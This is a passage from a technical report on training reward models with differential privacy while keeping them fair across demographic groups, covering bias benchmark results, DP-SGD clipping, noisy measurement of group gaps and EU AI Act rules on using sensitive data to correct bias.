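| CrowS-Pairs | 58.0% | 63.0% | 64.3% |
| WinoBias, grammar gives no clue | 50.3% | 58.8% | 62.1% |
| WinoBias, grammar gives the answer | 61.6% | 61.4% | 61.9% |

WinoBias tests how a model matches pronouns to people in sentences about occupations. The private model was less stereotyped on sentences where a model has to rely on associations between gender and jobs, but no different on those where grammar determines the answer. Tenorio and colleagues suggest that the noise weakened those associations. But VaultGemma, the private model, is also weaker, with benchmark results similar to those of GPT-2 XL from 2019, and the larger Gemma was the most stereotyped of the three. The private model may be less stereotyped because it learned less overall. Adding GPT-2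 XL to the comparison would help to test this.

The advantage was also much less clear in other tests. When the models wrote text, the gaps between groups were sometimes smaller for VaultGemma and sometimes larger. On multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, none of the three models did well enough for the bias scores to mean much.

The two studies may disagree because they added noise at different stages. A model trained privately from scratch has trouble learning stereotypes, whereas a model fine-tuned privately already has them, and the noise may keep it from learning the counterexamples. Reward models normally start from a language model trained without privacy, so the fine-tuning result is probably more relevant to them.

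Private fine-tuning also makes rare information harder to learn. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained a model with 6 billion parameters on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, 124 of them about AI topics too recent for the model to know. When the model was asked to write articles on those topics, the share of its claims that were correct was 32.9% before training, 37.7% after ordinary training, and 33.8% at $\varepsilon = 16$ and 31.6% at $\varepsilon = 8$ after private training. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the model had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics, although its training loss kept falling.

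Ramesh and colleagues also varied how often a fact appeared. A privately trained model learned a fact only after several repetitions, and under stricter privacy budgets even the highest frequencies they tried were not enough. A private reward model could similarly fail to learn a preference that only a few annotators express, but this is an analogy, since the experiment involved facts and not preferences.

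### The missing experiment on reward models

No published experiment appears to have measured the gaps between groups in a reward model trained with differential privacy. The closest is *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), which trained a model to predict different groups' survey answers while each group kept its own data. The model scored almost the same on a fairness index as one trained centrally. But the method adds no noise, so it doesn't test differential privacy, and the index uses the same lenient formula as APPA's.

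The experiment would not be hard to run. PRISM records its contributors' demographic details, so a developer could train Cho and Sun's reward model on it with and without noise and compare ranking accuracy for each group. The results would be imprecise for the smallest groups, though. If a fifth of the pairs were held out for testing, a group with 1% of the contributors would have about 116 test pairs, and its measured accuracy would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

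### How privacy can help fairness

User-level privacy can stop prolific annotators from dominating a reward model. Averaging each person's gradients before combining them across people would cut the weight of the busiest worker in the Reddit summary data from 14% to about 2%. Protecting single records does not have this effect, because each of that worker's records still counts separately.

However, giving each person equal weight does not give each group equal weight. If the prolific workers belong to a minority, that minority loses influence. AUP-RLHF, the user-level method described earlier, may also discard people whose preferences differ greatly from everyone else's.

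Privacy protection can also differ between groups. Suleymanov and colleagues cite studies in which membership inference worked better against underrepresented groups. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) treats such differences as a fairness problem in their own right and modifies DP-SGD to reduce them. Differential privacy gives everyone the same upper bound on risk, but actual risk can differ below that bound.

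Making a model fairer does not always make it leak more private information. Suleymanov and colleagues tested five fairness methods on classifiers and found that the effect on leakage depended on the method, the type of model and the size of the group.

### Imposing both constraints

Several methods try to correct DP-SGD's unequal effects. One gives each group its own clipping cap. In the example above, a cap of 4 for the minority would restore its contribution, but the noise must be large enough to hide any record, so it would have to be four times as large for everyone.

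DPSGD-Global-Adapt instead scales all the gradients down by the same factor. Dividing every gradient by 4 keeps the groups' gradients in proportion without requiring group labels, but it also makes the majority's gradients a quarter as large relative to the noise. When Demelius and colleagues tuned both methods, DPSGD-Global-Adapt narrowed the accuracy gap on only two of the six datasets.

Another approach adds a fairness constraint to private training. Choi and colleagues' constraint for reward models acts much like a weight on each record, and clipping can cancel part of this weighting. If a minority record's gradient is already at the clipping cap, a weight of 1.29 has no effect, while a weight of 0.64 on a majority record still reduces that record's influence. The constraint could then close the gap between the groups mainly by making the model learn less from the majority, which benefits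 neither group.

The Lagrange multiplier depends on the measured gap, and each measurement uses some of the privacy budget. Changing one record can move the average of a 500-record group by 0.002. If each measurement has a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.03, which is barely workable with a tolerance of 0.05. For a group of 50 records, the standard deviation is about 0.3, which makes the measurement useless. This noise adds to the sampling error that already weakens the fairness certificate for small groups.

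Adding data is a simpler remedy. In the 2024 study of private fine-tuning, adding copies of training texts with the genders swapped reduced gender bias. Each copy contains the same person's information as the original, so a developer has to clip the combined gradient of the two or accept a weaker privacy guarantee for that person.

A developer could also handle privacy and fairness in separate stages. They would fit a private reward model to the sensitive records, then apply fairness constraints to the policy using a separate panel of volunteers who agree to give their demographic details. For the original records, the second stage is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken their privacy protection. It can't recover minority preferences hidden by the noise, but the volunteers' own judgements could supply some of them.

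### Fairness checks need sensitive data

Checking for a gap between groups, or training under a constraint like Choi and colleagues', requires knowing who belongs to each group, which is often the information people most want to keep private. Three main methods reduce this exposure, and a rough calculation shows the drawbacks of each. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of the majority's 9,500 records correctly but only 50% of the minority's 500.

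People could randomise their own group label before sending it. At $\varepsilon = 1$, 27% of the labels flip, and only about one in eight people labelled as minority members is one. The measured gap then falls from 20 points to 2. A developer who knows the flip rate and the groups' true sizes can correct for this, but the standard error of the corrected gap is nearly 10 points, compared with 2.3 when the labels are accurate.

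A developer could instead infer the group from a person's writing. Even if the inference is right 90% of the time for both groups, only 32% of the people assigned to the minority belong to it, and the gap appears to be 6 points. The errors are also unlikely to be random. A dialect classifier, for example, finds the members of a group who write in the dialect and misses the rest. Inferring the group also creates a record of something sensitive that people may have chosen not to disclose.

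The most accurate option is a trusted auditor who holds the true group labels and releases only noisy averages. This arrangement has the same advantages and risks as a trusted collector of preference labels. Every new audit also uses more of the privacy budget.

### EU rules on using sensitive data to correct bias

In July 2026, the EU amended its AI Act to let more developers and users of AI process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, made the change and describes detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest. The old Article 10(5) covered only providers of high-risk AI systems. Its replacement, Article 4a, also covers companies that use those systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models.

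Article 4a covers "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, political opinions and health. Sex and age are not among them, so ordinary data protection rules apply to a comparison of men and women. For systems that are not high-risk, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Using the data must be strictly necessary in every case. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a developer also has to:

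- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough;
- limit reuse and apply state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation;
- control and document who has access;
- keep the data from other parties;
- delete the data after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first;
- record why using the data was strictly necessary.

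These conditions are close to what the EU's data protection authorities had asked for. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the authorities recommended strict necessity, a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards.

The extended permission does not require anyone to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems must do so, but according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for many of those systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026.

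Two of the conditions make the remedies above harder to use. The ban on access by other parties seems to rule out giving the data to an outside auditor, whose independent check would be more credible than the developer's own. Under the deletion rule, a developer who retrains the reward model a year later may have to collect the group labels again. A panel of volunteers may avoid both problems, because explicit consent is a separate legal basis under EU data protection law.
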